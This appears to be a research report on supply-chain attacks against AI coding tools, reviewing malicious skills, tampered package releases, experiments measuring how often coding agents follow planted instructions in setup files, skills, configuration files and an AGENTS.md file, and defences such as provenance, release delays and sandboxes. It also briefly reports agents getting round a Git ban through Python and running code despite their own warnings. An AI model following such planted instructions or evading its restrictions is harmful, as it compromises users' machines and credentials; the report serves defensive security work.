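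Most malicious skills use the agent to reach the user's computer. Guo and colleagues collected 703 malicious skills from 50 ClawHub accounts, and two researchers checked each one. Of these, 609 tried to get ordinary malware installed, usually by presenting it as something the skill needed. Only 12, or 1.7%, attacked the agent itself by rewriting its goals, identity or instructions. Two accounts had published 81% of the sample, so these figures mostly reflect the habits of a few attackers.

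Attackers often targeted people who were not programmers. OpenSourceMalware's *The Software Supply Chain Malware Landscape* grouped 707 malicious ClawHub skills from early 2026 by apparent target. Cryptocurrency and finance users were the largest group at 32%, followed by people in marketing and social media at 19%, while developers made up 12%. A company that protects only its engineers' agents would leave many of these targets unprotected.

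### How long tampered versions stayed available

The exposure window for hijacked versions of legitimate tools usually lasts only hours. The table lists nine well-documented cases, most of them from the case reports above. The times for Nx come from Schneider's *Dependency cooldowns*, and the figure for the password manager Bitwarden comes from Phoenix Security.

| Tampered release | Time available |
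|---|---:|
| Bitwarden's command-line tool, April 2026 | 1.5 hours |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 2.5 hours |
| axios, March 2026 | About 3 hours |
| Telnyx, March 2026 | 3.7 hours |
| Nx, August 2025 | 4 to 5 hours |
| Cline, February 2026 | About 8 hours |
| Claude Code extension on Cursor's marketplace, October 2026 | 11 hours |
| Trivy's GitHub action, March 2026 | 12 hours |
| Amazon Q extension, July 2025 | 31.5 hours |

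The median is between four and five hours, and the range is 1.5 to 31.5 hours. These are famous cases with good records, so they are not a random sample. Adding Notepad++ would raise the median only to about six hours but extend the range to six months. Nesbitt (2026) reports in *Package Managers Need to Cool Down* that William Woodruff, a security engineer, examined ten supply-chain attacks and found that eight had windows of less than a week.

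Detection accounts for only part of the time a malicious package stays available. PyPI received its first report about LiteLLM 79 minutes after the upload and took another 72 minutes to quarantine the package. For Telnyx, the two stages took 105 and 117 minutes. Instant detection would therefore have cut these windows by only about half. It would have made even less difference for axios. The security company Socket flagged it within about six minutes, according to Heffner, but the malicious versions stayed up for about three hours.

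Packages that were malicious from the start can last much longer, because fewer people use them and notice problems. *CHASE* (2026) cites one that stole Amazon cloud credentials and stayed on PyPI from March 2021 to November 2024, with 37,100 downloads. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes eight npm packages that attackers had published since August 2023. Their 40,000 downloads over three years were about a third of what LiteLLM's malicious versions received in two and a half hours. eSecurity Planet's *Malicious npm Packages Hit 40,000 Downloads as Advisory Gaps Persist* (2026) reports that public advisories did not cover all the malicious packages, so a company that relied on advisories could have missed some.

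Registries' response times look much better, partly because they are measured from when somebody reports a package. PyPI (2025) handled 66% of that year's malware reports within four hours and 92% within a day, and the slowest took four days. But PyPI could remove a package that had gone unnoticed for three years and still record a fast response. Earlier, PyPI (2024) measured the whole time packages were online and found that it had fallen from months to hours. That analysis left out nights and weekends, when PyPI had less staff cover, and attackers can choose those times, as the Amazon Q intruder did.

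Removing a package from the registry does not remove every copy. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* reports more than 4,500 malicious packages on mirrors, servers that keep their own copies of PyPI's files. *Beyond Takedown* (2026) notes that malicious code for the Go programming language can also remain available from a download server after its original source is cleaned up. Computers that installed the malware stay infected until somebody cleans them. Malik reports that the axios backdoor was still active at a healthcare organisation in July 2026, more than three months after npm removed the malicious versions.

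## Controlled experiments: how often coding agents can be turned

Incident counts include only detected attacks, so they are a poor guide to how often a coding agent follows a malicious instruction it encounters. Researchers can measure this by planting the instruction themselves and running the agent many times. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, attack success rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model, the program around it, the developer's request and how the researchers defined success.

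### Bad packages in setup instructions

Developers often ask an agent to set up a project they have just downloaded. In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, Bagmar and Saraf (2026) tested whether an attacker could exploit that request by editing only the project's documentation and configuration files. The attacker in their threat model can also publish packages and run a package server, but has no access to the developer's computer and has not broken into any registry.

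The study covered nine combinations of a model and a harness, the program that passes requests to the model and runs its commands. Each combination faced twelve scenarios. Most scenarios ran ten times, while others ran 30 times with a range of packages. Every agent got the same request to install the dependencies and check that the project worked, with no mention of security. An attack counted as caught only if the agent avoided or flagged it before installing the package, since a malicious package can run code during installation.

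The table gives the number of runs in which each agent caught five of the attacks.

| Harness and model | Name missing a hyphen or dot | Untrusted server, local address | Untrusted server, public address | Untrusted server hidden in a package list | Version with a known flaw |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 30/30 | 10/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 | 0/30 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 19/30 | 3/10 | 0/10 | 3/10 | 0/30 |
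| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 23/30 | 0/10 | 0/10 | 0/10 | 0/30 |
| Copilot CLI, Opus 4.8 | 30/30 | 1/10 | 10/10 | 3/10 | 0/30 |
| Copilot CLI, Sonnet 4.6 | 25/30 | 0/10 | 10/10 | 0/10 | 0/30 |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.5 | 29/30 | 0/10 | 0/10 | 1/10 | 0/30 |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.3-codex | 29/30 | 3/10 | 0/10 | 6/10 | 0/30 |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.4-mini | 30/30 | 0/10 | 0/10 | 2/10 | 0/30 |
| Cursor, automatic model choice | 2/30 | 0/10 | 0/10 | 0/10 | 0/30 |

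All nine combinations caught obvious misspellings in package names in at least 29 of 30 runs, but most installed packages from an untrusted server. Bagmar and Saraf suspect that models were trained on many security advisories about misspelled packages, whereas instructions to use an extra server are routine in companies. A threat model that lists typosquatting but not untrusted servers would omit the easier attack.

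The results in the last column are less serious than they look, because the package in that scenario is genuine and its flaw does nothing until somebody exploits it. In 28 of 30 runs, Opus 4.8 in Claude Code installed the package and then named the flaw. That would give a developer time to upgrade, though the same warning about a malicious package would come too late.

Some agents investigated before refusing. When Opus 4.8 in Claude Code caught the package on the local server, it downloaded the file without installing it, unpacked it and found code that collected keys and sent them elsewhere. In every run, all nine combinations also refused to install a package that an error message recommended. No agent raised a false alarm on the few clean projects the researchers ran as a control.

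Other agents could have recognised the attack but did not check. In a separate test, Sonnet 4.6 installed the malicious package in all ten runs. When the researchers then asked for a quick security review of what it had installed, it identified the problem every time.

The harness made a large difference. On an identical project, Opus 4.8 caught the local server in all ten runs in Claude Code but in only nine of 30 in a longer test with Copilot CLI. Sonnet 4.6 did the reverse with the public server, always catching it in Copilot CLI and never in Claude Code. Bagmar and Saraf attribute the differences to Claude Code's pause before running commands and Copilot CLI's more security-focused built-in prompt. These explanations are plausible but less certain than the difference in results, because changing the harness changes many things at once.

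Ten runs are also too few to estimate the detection rate precisely. An agent that catches an attack in all ten could still miss it more than a quarter of the time, based on the usual 95% confidence interval. The experiment also did not test human developers on the same task, so it cannot establish that agents are easier to fool than people.

### How the developer's request and the attacker's goal change the result

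*Beyond the Payload* (2026) describes tests in which researchers poisoned files in a repository and varied what the developer asked for, with about 40 runs of each combination. The table shows how often the attack succeeded, followed by how often the agent raised an alert.

| Agent and model | Prepare the environment | Run the tests | Fix a bug |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 31% / 33% | 51% / 10% | 5% / 3% |
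| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 25% / 33% | 45% / 3% | 15% / 5% |
| OpenCode, GPT-5.4 | 17% / 20% | 12% / 3% | 0% / 0% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 6% / 39% | 13% / 8% | 3% / 0% |

Codex with GPT-5.4 was about ten times as likely to fall for the attack when running tests as when fixing a bug, though the attacker had poisoned a test file in both cases. GPT-5.4 was also much safer in OpenCode than in Codex, which supports Bagmar and Saraf's finding about harnesses.

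A thief who poisons a popular project can accept that a third of the agents will warn their users, as long as enough others don't. But a spy targeting one company may lose the operation to a single warning, and would do better to attack through the tests, where agents raised far fewer alerts.

*CARI* (2026) compares a bare research agent with commercial agents when an attack reaches them at run time. With GPT-5.4-mini, the overall success rate was 84.7% against the research agent and 61.3% against Codex. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was 98.0% against the research agent and 58.7% against Claude Code. These percentages are consistent with about 150 runs per agent.

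Those averages obscure large differences between attacks. The commercial agents installed an untrusted dependency in at least 93% of runs, but never added a fake login key or changed file permissions. The researchers point out that the failed attacks contained explicit security-sensitive commands, so the agents may have been reacting to the wording. Either way, an attacker could instead get the agent to install a package that adds the login key.

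### Skills that steer the choice of packages

A poisoned skill influences an agent earlier, when the agent decides which packages a program needs. In *Trust Me, Import This*, Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker who can edit a skill that developers install but cannot change the model or the developers' requests. Their skill steered models towards an invented package, whose name an attacker could register.

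They tested five open models: Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-4-mini and three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder. As a baseline, they used a skill that openly recommended the package. An automated system then refined the wording over ten rounds. On one set of coding requests, this raised the success rate from 7% to 79% for Llama, from 12% to 35% for Phi and from 87.5% to 100% for the largest Qwen model. On requests based on popular questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow, the refined skills succeeded 21% to 62% of the time.

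The researchers generated one answer per request, and the largest Qwen model's percentages are consistent with test sets of only about 30 to 40 requests. For these main results they also switched off the parts of their system that rewarded subtlety and penalised naming the package, so the rates are best treated as an upper limit for a skill that has to escape notice.

That experiment measured which packages appeared in the model's answers, without installing any. In *Harmless Yet Harmful*, Hsu, Yu and colleagues (2026) also checked whether agents ran the installation command. Their skill encourages the model to be imaginative and thorough, without naming any package. This makes the model invent more package names, and an attacker could register the most common ones.

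With this skill, agents tried to install an invented package in 91% of cases in Claude Code, 82% in OpenHands and 60% in OpenCode. With a version designed to look more natural, the rate was 28% to 43%, and with an ordinary skill it never exceeded 3.3%. The Claude Code result probably describes Anthropic's harness running another company's model, because the researchers used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B unless they stated otherwise. The 91% figure overstates the chance of a compromise, because the attacker gains nothing unless they have already registered the exact name the model invents.

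Other studies define success differently again. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) reports one rate for code that imports the malicious package and a stricter one for code that also runs and triggers the malicious behaviour. *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* found Gemini CLI substantially easier to exploit than Qwen Code, and it counts runs in which the agent only showed that it intended to run the harmful command. News reports tend to pick out the highest figure, such as the "up to 85%" in Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data*. Because of these differences, rates from different studies are not a sound basis for ranking agents.

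### Changes that stay in configuration files

An attacker may want a command to run every day, long after the agent has finished its task. *Cuckoo Attack* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the attacker publishes a copy of a real connector with altered installation instructions. When a developer asks an agent to install the copy, the agent edits the connector's settings, as expected, but includes the attacker's command. The command then runs whenever the connector starts.

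The developer in this threat model watches the agent and refuses obviously destructive commands, but the agent may summarise the change only as an edit to a settings file. The researchers also surveyed 124 users of AI code editors, and 80% had let an agent configure their environment from a README file or were willing to.

The attack worked in eight of nine pairings of an agent and an editor, using GPT-4.1, Claude 4, Qwen 3 and Doubao Seed 1.6. It failed in Cursor, probably because Cursor filtered the researchers' method of joining two commands. The researchers expect other configuration files in Cursor to remain vulnerable. The results are yes-or-no for each product, so they do not measure how often the attack would succeed.

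The researchers compared approval settings but did not run a harmless control. With automatic approval off, the eight successful attacks needed between one and five clicks from the user. With it on, six needed no clicks and one needed a single click; the eighth was against a product without this setting. Claude 4 refused an openly malicious command in one agent, but the models accepted risky commands that looked like part of the setup.

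This kind of attack would suit a patient intruder. If antivirus software deletes the malware, the command in the settings file can download it again the next time the connector starts.

### Penetration tests of deployed systems

In a penetration test, a system's owner lets specialists attack it to find weaknesses. The testers look for any route that works, so they can show how far an intruder could get but not how often an attack would succeed.

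In 2025, Eykholt and colleagues tested an isolated copy of the GitHub bug-fixing assistant described earlier, running it with open models. They had access to its source code, which saved them time. They found that someone permitted only to view the code and open issues could take control of the assistant's host. They hid instructions in the text of an issue so that the model could read them but a person viewing the page could not. The assistant was allowed to run only a short list of commands, but some of them could start other programs.

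From there, the testers opened a connection to an outside server and reached storage containing copies of other repositories that used the assistant. Monitoring did not flag this activity, because it came from a trusted internal service. The development team had argued that a user who tags an issue for the assistant consents to everything it then does, but that consent is a weak safeguard if the user cannot see the instructions.

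The other test covered a platform for building agents. The model's output included a warning that the code the testers requested might be unsafe, but the model wrote and ran it anyway. Counting the warning as a successful defence would have misclassified this case. The testers also found that data stayed in storage between sessions, so one user might have been able to read another's files.

The team reviewed OpenClaw's design in February 2026 to see whether its security had improved. They found more layers of protection, but the agent's main session still ran without isolation by default. A hijacked agent could in theory change its own settings and turn off its safeguards.

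### Older and newer models

None of the models named in these experiments was among the strongest available by December 2026. The skill experiments are the most dated because they relied mainly on small open models that were already old when the papers appeared. GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, used in the configuration-file tests, are also out of date. Bagmar and Saraf's models are the closest to current, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both released stronger models since.

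Newer models were not consistently safer. GPT-5.5 did only slightly better than GPT-5.4 on two of the three tasks in *Beyond the Payload*, and worse on the third. In Bagmar and Saraf's tests, GPT-5.5 caught the hidden server once in ten runs, while the older GPT-5.3-codex caught it six times, though that gap could be chance. Among the Qwen models, the largest was usually the easiest to steer, perhaps because it followed instructions better. The main evidence that a stronger model can help comes from Opus 4.8, but its results also depended on the harness.

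A company should therefore not use any of these percentages as the attack success rate against its own agents. It would get a much better estimate by repeating a few of the tests with the exact model, harness and approval settings its developers use.

### What the success rates leave out

The earlier worked example multiplied the number of attempts by the chance of success and the damage. These experiments help estimate only the chance of success, because the researchers choose the attacker's goal in advance and make sure that the agent meets the attack. The results don't show how many attackers will attempt such attacks or why.

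Suppose a company's agents set up 1,000 outside projects a year, and one project in 10,000 contains a malicious instruction. If the agents follow 90% of such instructions, the company should expect a compromise about once every 11 years. If they follow only 45%, it should expect one about every 22 years. But if one project in 1,000 is malicious and the agents follow 90% of the instructions, it should expect almost one a year. These numbers are invented, but the share of projects that are malicious is probably far less certain than the rate at which agents follow malicious instructions.

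A low success rate is also less reassuring when an attacker has many potential victims. If an attack works 12.5% of the time and reaches 20 developers independently, it has a 93% chance of compromising at least one of them. That is good enough for a thief who will take anyone's keys, but a spy who needs one particular developer still has only a 12.5% chance of compromising that person.

Tests outside the laboratory partly fill this gap. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reported in August 2026 that researchers had found unclaimed references in llms.txt files, which direct AI agents to documentation, on 120 domains. Agents inside corporate networks then installed code through these references. This is evidence that agents encounter such openings during ordinary work, but it does not show how often criminals use them.

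### The instruction file in a Downloads folder

In October 2026, Forever Security reported a real attempt that closely resembled the experiments. *Markdown Is the New Executable* describes a file called AGENTS.md in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. Codex treats a file with that name as instructions for the project it is working on. This one contained instructions to change Codex's settings for the whole computer and install function-color, a malicious npm package. Forever Security's monitoring software blocked the package before any of its code ran.

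*AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (Markovic, 2026) reports that when the researchers then tested the file themselves, Codex ran the program it specified in more than 90% of attempts. Most tests used a harmless stand-in that opened a calculator, and the real package ran once on an isolated machine. The file was about 13 kilobytes long and read like dull engineering guidelines, which seems to have helped, because Codex refused a short request to install the package.

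The researchers wrote a different file for Claude Code, meant to redirect the agent's traffic and capture the user's login token. It worked about half the time. The results for the two agents can't be fairly compared because the files differed in both wording and goal.

The 90% rate also applies only in folders that Codex trusts. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) explains that Codex ignores such a file in other folders, and that it trusts Downloads after a user has run Codex there. Forever Security says about half of its customers run an agent in Downloads, but companies that buy agent monitoring may not be typical.

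Forever Security reported that nobody knew where the file came from. The user could have downloaded it with a project, or another program could have put it there. The company showed that a website can save such a file without a click, but it claimed in its headline that attackers are doing so. It also sells protection against this kind of attack, which is a reason to treat its broader warnings with some caution.

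It argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because their agents followed instruction files as designed. That is too generous to the companies, since a harness could treat a folder that websites can write to as untrusted. By 2 November, neither company appeared to have responded publicly.

The case is evidence that somebody outside a laboratory has tried this kind of attack, but one attempt cannot establish how common such attacks are. The file is also limited evidence of motive. The changed settings would have run the attacker's command in every later Codex session, which suggests that the attacker wanted lasting access but not why. The payload in function-color would be better evidence of motive.

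## Defences: what each one stops and how well it has been tested

An update to an AI developer tool goes through code review, a build pipeline and a store before it reaches a developer's machine, and each step has defences. Release delays and checks on provenance records have the best evidence, because a researcher has tried them on reconstructions of real attacks. The evidence for most of the other defences is a handful of cases in which attackers got past a defence or took advantage of its absence.

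### Code review and build pipelines

A reviewer who knows the project can spot a hostile change before it enters the code. Review is much less effective against a contributor like Jia Tan, who became a maintainer of XZ Utils. It also fails if a proposed change runs before anyone has read it. Build services often test pull requests automatically, and the Amazon Q intruder used this to obtain a token that allowed changes to the repository without a reviewer's approval.

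GitHub (2026) closed one common version of this route in June. Automated jobs use a standard step to fetch a project's code. In the job types that attackers exploit most often, that step no longer fetches code from an outsider's copy of the project unless the maintainers opt out. GitHub made the same change to older versions of the step, so it also protects projects pinned to one of them. Owners can now restrict who can start automated jobs and which events can trigger them.

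Least privilege means giving each job only the access it needs. LiteLLM's pipeline broke this rule by exposing publishing keys to the Trivy scanner. Jobs can also affect each other through shared files, such as the cache at Cline.

Since June, jobs that untrusted people can trigger have had read-only access to GitHub's shared cache. This should block the most direct way of moving from a minor job to a release job. GitHub gives no figures on how many attacks its changes have prevented. GitHub is also testing a network firewall for automated jobs, but so far it only logs outgoing connections, so it could reveal a theft but not stop it.

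### Publishing credentials and release approval

Trusted publishing lets a project release packages without storing a publishing key. The maintainer tells the registry which automated job may publish the package. When that job runs, the build service gives it a short-lived token proving its identity, and the registry accepts the upload. PyPI introduced the system in 2023, and npm and crates.io, the Rust registry, followed in July 2025, according to Robert. In GitHub's view, removing long-lived credentials from the pipeline is the best single step a project can take.

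The maintainer also has to revoke old upload tokens. In 2024, attackers published two malicious versions of the Python package Ultralytics through the project's own workflow. They then published two more with a token that nobody had revoked (Santos-Grueiro, 2026, *A Difference Without a Distinction*). Since January 2026, crates.io has let projects refuse every upload that does not use trusted publishing. npm has begun to phase out tokens that bypass two-factor login (Gooding, 2026, *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default*).

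A short-lived token gives little protection if the attacker's code is already running inside the job that receives it. npm addresses this with staged publishing, described in GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026). The job can only queue a new version, which a maintainer must then approve with a second login factor, preferably from a trusted device. An attacker who hijacks the pipeline therefore still has to get past the maintainer.

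Staged publishing fails if the maintainer approves a queued release without checking it. It may also fail if the attacker has taken over the maintainer's computer or account. According to Expert Insights, the axios attacker tricked the lead maintainer into giving up credentials and then published by hand. Staged publishing would have added a step, but an attacker who can trick a maintainer into giving up one login code may be able to get a second.

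npm also makes high-impact accounts read-only for 72 hours after they change their email address or use a recovery code, which gives the real owner time to object. The length of the freeze is contentious. InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) quotes a developer who thought three days far too short for someone who was ill or travelling. Another described buying the expired email domain of a package's only author for $8. A password reset could then have given the buyer a way to send code to roughly 70,000 companies. No freeze of a few days would help an author who had stopped reading that address.

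### Why a valid provenance record does not prove that a package is safe

A provenance record is signed evidence of which source code and build process produced a package. On npm and PyPI, the signing certificate lists the repository, the workflow file that contains the job's instructions, and the branch or tag of the code. If a thief uses a stolen token to upload a package from a laptop, the record is usually missing, and a user's software can treat its absence as a warning.

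Coker reports Google's finding that TeamPCP, which Google calls UNC6780, can publish compromised packages that pass automated trust checks. The group's Dustmaker malware makes this possible by taking tokens from the memory of GitHub's build machines.

In May, an attacker opened a pull request to TanStack that ran code inside the project's repository and planted files in a shared cache. When the real release job loaded those files, the attacker's code took the job's identity token from memory and uploaded packages directly to npm. All 84 malicious versions had provenance records pointing to the correct repository, workflow and branch, according to SLSA (2026).

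Those records were accurate, since the packages did come from a job in TanStack's repository and nobody had forged a signature. But a provenance record identifies the job that built a package without establishing that all the code running in that job was trustworthy. The strictest build level in the SLSA framework therefore also requires isolated builds, so that one build cannot poison a cache that another uses.

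The attack on Red Hat's npm packages, which Proulx (2026) analysed in June, exploited a different gap. npm's trusted publishing checked the name of the workflow file but accepted it from any branch, so the attackers published from a throwaway branch without touching the protected main branch. The provenance record named the throwaway branch, but nobody checked it.

Checking the branch causes many false alarms. Santos-Grueiro tested a rule that raises an alert whenever any part of the signing identity changes. It flagged 75.8% of packages with at least two signed releases, largely because many projects sign each release from a new tag. Ignoring branches and tags cut the share to 13.9%, but would also have hidden the clue in the Red Hat case. Santos-Grueiro suggests accepting any tag while still checking branches for projects that sign from them.

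The same study tested a simpler rule in pnpm, an alternative installer for npm packages. The rule blocks a new version if its publishing evidence is weaker than that of an earlier one. Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 12 attacks that used stolen credentials, and the rule flagged 17 of their 41 malicious releases. It could not flag the other 24 because those packages had never published provenance, so a release without it was normal. The attackers could have used the access they already had to add their own evidence and get 15 of the 17 flagged releases past the rule.

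The worm code released in May already adds provenance to its own releases, according to Datadog Security Labs. Santos-Grueiro counted 119 malicious npm versions that attackers had published through the projects' own trusted publishers, and pnpm's rule caught none of them.

The rule also blocked legitimate software, stopping the installation of 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages and 76 of 997 recently updated ones. A single release caused 14 of the 16 failures among the popular packages. A maintainer had published it by hand as a security fix for an old version of semver, a package with about a billion weekly downloads. A company that enables the rule should exempt such a release by its exact version number, because exempting the whole package would also let in a later attack.

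Some developers want authors to sign packages with their own keys, as Linux distributions have done since the 1990s. A critic quoted by InfoQ replied that a compromised build system will sign malicious packages too. That is true if the build system holds the key. If the maintainer kept the key on a separate device, signing would work more like staged publishing and would depend just as much on the maintainer checking what they approve.

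### Marketplaces and suppliers

An integrity check compares the file a user receives with the one the publisher released. It would be the natural defence against the Cursor marketplace breach, in which the attacker replaced cached copies of a genuine extension. The editor must get the expected signature or hash from somewhere other than the cache, or an intruder could replace it along with the extension.

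The check also has to continue after installation. The security company Knostic altered an extension inside Cursor's local folder without needing permission or triggering an integrity failure. Malware already on a laptop could use the same weakness to hide in an extension the developer trusts.

A matching signature doesn't help if the user has chosen the wrong publisher. Koi found that several AI code editors recommended extensions that did not exist on Open VSX, the marketplace they used. Anyone could have registered the missing names and uploaded malware, which the editors would have recommended to developers. Koi registered names itself and uploaded harmless placeholders. Marketplaces can prevent this by reserving well-known publishers' names, and editor makers can prevent it by checking every recommendation against the marketplace they use.

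Makers also need to limit what their suppliers can access, since the Cursor breach began with a supplier's key. A maker can remove secrets from records before sharing them, share only the records the supplier needs, and set the access to expire. Automatic tools for removing secrets may miss a password in an unusual format, so the maker should be ready to replace any credential that could have been in the shared records.

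### Release delays

A release delay gives other people time to find a malicious version before a company installs it. The company doesn't need to know what the malware looks like, so attackers can't defeat the delay by disguising their code. But the delay works only if somebody discovers the attack before it ends.

Suppose 1,000 companies use the same tool and each checks for updates once a day, at times spread evenly over the day. An attacker publishes a bad version, which remains the newest until the store removes it. The table shows how many companies install it if removal takes 11 hours, as in the Cursor case, or 30 days.

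| Company's rule | Removed after 11 hours | Removed after 30 days |
|---|---:|---:|
| Install at the next daily check | About 458 | 1,000 |
| Wait one day | 0 | 1,000 |
| Wait seven days | 0 | 1,000 |
| Wait 31 days | 0 | 0 |

If an attack takes about 30 days to discover, a seven-day delay only shortens the infection to about 23 days. That might still save some data, but a spy could do a lot in three weeks.

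Real attacks with stolen credentials have mostly been closer to the first case. The malicious releases in Santos-Grueiro's study stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A strict one-day delay would have kept out 36 of the 41, and a seven-day delay 40. A three-day delay would also have kept out 40, because every release with a known removal time was gone within two and a half days. The study covers attacks that somebody discovered and documented, so the results are weak evidence of how well a delay would work against quiet espionage like the Notepad++ compromise.

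Malware can still be found if everybody waits to install new packages, because security companies scan them as soon as they appear. An outside researcher caught the TanStack attack in 20 minutes, according to Reinhardt's *TanStack published its npm supply-chain postmortem*. Delays may work less well against a tampered copy in a company's private cache, because scanners that watch a public registry would not see it.

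Malicious code can also arrive under an old version. In the Trivy attack, the attackers pointed old version tags at new code, so a delay based on the tag's age would have let it through. Users can avoid this by pinning the exact commit, which identifies the code itself. PyPI closed a similar gap in July 2026 by blocking new files on releases more than 14 days old, the security company Aviatrix reports. This stops an attacker from adding malware to an old release that users consider safe.

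### The cost of late security fixes

Delaying updates also leaves known flaws open for longer. Attackers exploited React2Shell, a flaw in a popular web framework, days after its disclosure, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report*. A company that delayed every update by a week could still have been without the fix when the attacks began.

A rough calculation shows how this can outweigh the benefit. Suppose that, without a delay, five in every 100 companies would install a malicious release each year. Suppose also that each company needs ten urgent security fixes a year, and that each day without a fix carries a 0.1% chance of a break-in. Each day of delay would then cause about one extra break-in a year across 100 companies. The numbers are invented, except for the share of malicious releases kept out, which comes from Santos-Grueiro's results.

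| Delay | Malicious installs avoided | Break-ins caused by late fixes | Net benefit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One day | 4.4 | 1 | 3.4 |
| Three days | 4.9 | 3 | 1.9 |
| Seven days | 4.9 | 7 | -2.1 |

On these assumptions, a one-day delay is best and a seven-day delay does more harm than good. If the company exempts security fixes, most of the harm disappears and three days becomes better than one. A delay long enough to stop the 30-day attack would be very hard to justify without such an exemption.

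Since July, Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates, has waited three days before proposing ordinary updates but has proposed security updates immediately. According to npm's changelog, npm now warns users when a delay they have set blocks a security fix, and lets them exempt chosen packages from the delay. These exemptions are less useful when a maintainer fixes a flaw without announcing it, because the update then looks like any other.

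Few projects used delays that they had to turn on themselves. Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, examined 1,462 popular repositories. Only 135 (9%) had adopted Dependabot's delay in the ten months to April 2026. Most delays were set to seven days, and none of the repositories had removed the delay completely. Of the 75 projects that adopted it purely for security, 43 did so after an automated checker warned them. Defaults and warnings therefore seem more likely than written advice to get projects to use delays.

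### Install scripts and current registry rules

Many malicious packages run their code during installation, through scripts that npm used to start automatically. GitHub (2026) announced in June that version 12 of npm would run such scripts only if the user's project allowed them. That version came out on 8 July and also blocks the automatic compilation step that one wave of the Miasma worm used to avoid scanners.

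This is a kind of allow-list, a set of things the user has approved in advance. It protects the laptop or build machine during installation, but not when the developer later runs the program. Attackers have already adapted. Expert Insights describes packages hijacked in June that had a task hidden in their project settings. The task ran when a developer opened the package's folder as a trusted workspace.

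The main registry and update rules now include the following.

| Rule | Started | On by default |
|---|---|---|
| npm: block install scripts | July 2026 | Yes |
| npm: 72-hour freeze after sensitive account changes | June 2026 | Yes, for high-impact accounts |
| npm: staged publishing | May 2026 | No |
| npm: release delay | Early 2026 | No |
| pnpm 11: one-day release delay | 2026 | Yes, with exceptions |
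| Dependabot: three-day release delay | July 2026 | Yes, except for security updates |
| PyPI: no new files after 14 days | July 2026 | Yes |
| crates.io: trusted publishing only | January 2026 | No |

Robert writes that pnpm 11 does not install versions less than 24 hours old, but Santos-Grueiro found that its default allows a newer version if no suitable older one exists. Users who want a strict delay have to set it explicitly. InfoQ points out that npm's strongest protections for publishers are still optional.

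Companies can also use allow-lists of packages and editor extensions to block look-alikes and obscure tools that nobody has checked. These lists would not have blocked the tampered Amazon Q or Nx Console extensions, which many companies would have had good reason to approve.

### Sandboxes and approval of commands

A sandbox limits what a coding agent can reach, even after a prompt injection has taken control of the agent. The agent works inside a container or a small virtual machine with only the project's files, so it can't read or delete the developer's other folders. This fits the UK National Cyber Security Centre's advice to rely on ordinary safeguards that constrain a system's actions.

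The agent's credentials should stay outside too, including the model key that Vyskočil and colleagues want to hide from it. A separate program can hold the key there and add it to approved requests. A hijacked agent could still run up a bill through that program, but it couldn't give the key to anyone else.

Their own sandbox, Terok, treats the model, the text it reads and the code it writes as untrusted. It trusts the host computer and the software that isolates the container, so its threat model excludes attacks that break out of the container. Similar products include Docker Sandboxes, microsandbox, nono and NVIDIA's OpenShell. Some use small virtual machines, while nono relies on restrictions built into the operating system.

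Code that leaves the sandbox is a harder problem. Liu and colleagues found that attacks could succeed even when the assistant had no direct access to the terminal, because it could write harmful commands into source files that the developer would later run. A sandbox therefore protects the laptop while the agent works, but somebody still has to review the code or run that in a sandbox too. Unrestricted network access is another gap, because an agent that can reach any website can send the project's source code anywhere.

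Lists of approved commands are a poor substitute for isolation. Liu and colleagues report that versions of Cursor before 2.3 let some commands built into the terminal run even when the list was empty. Vyskočil and colleagues cite reports of agents that got round a ban on Git by doing the same work through a Python script. The agents may only have been trying to finish their task, but an attacker could use prompt injection to exploit the same gap.

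Asking the developer to approve each command works better, as long as the developer reads the requests. It fails if an attack runs before the request appears. Liu and colleagues describe a flaw in Claude Code that let a poisoned project file run code before the user was asked whether to trust the project. Developers also find it easier to take requests seriously when they are rare, so a company could let the agent work freely inside its sandbox and require approval only for actions with outside effects, such as publishing a package or changing a cloud server.

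A second model can review commands instead of a person. Vyskočil and colleagues accept that this can be effective, but point out that an attacker who can trick one model may be able to trick two. Model review is a reasonable extra check inside a sandbox, but a weak replacement for the sandbox itself.

### The dispute over Cursor's stored keys

A sandbox for the agent does not protect keys from the editor's extensions, which usually run outside it. On 1 February 2026, the security company LayerX reported to Cursor that any extension could read the API keys and login tokens the editor stored. Cursor kept them in an ordinary database on the user's computer instead of the operating system's protected storage. LayerX rated the flaw 8.2 out of 10 for severity and built an extension to demonstrate it. Cursor had not changed the design by 28 April.

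Cursor did not dispute that extensions could read the database. It replied that this was "the same trust boundary as any other local application", since the user had chosen to install the extension and malicious software on a computer could read many programs' data. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Extension Flaw Exposes Developer API Keys* (2026) reports that Cursor considers users responsible for defining their trust boundaries, but this is LayerX's summary and goes further than the reply LayerX quotes.

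Cursor is right that its extensions have the same access as the editor, as they do in Visual Studio Code. Moving the keys to protected storage might not be enough, because an extension running inside Cursor may be able to request them as if it were Cursor. LayerX therefore also wants Cursor to isolate extensions from the stored credentials.

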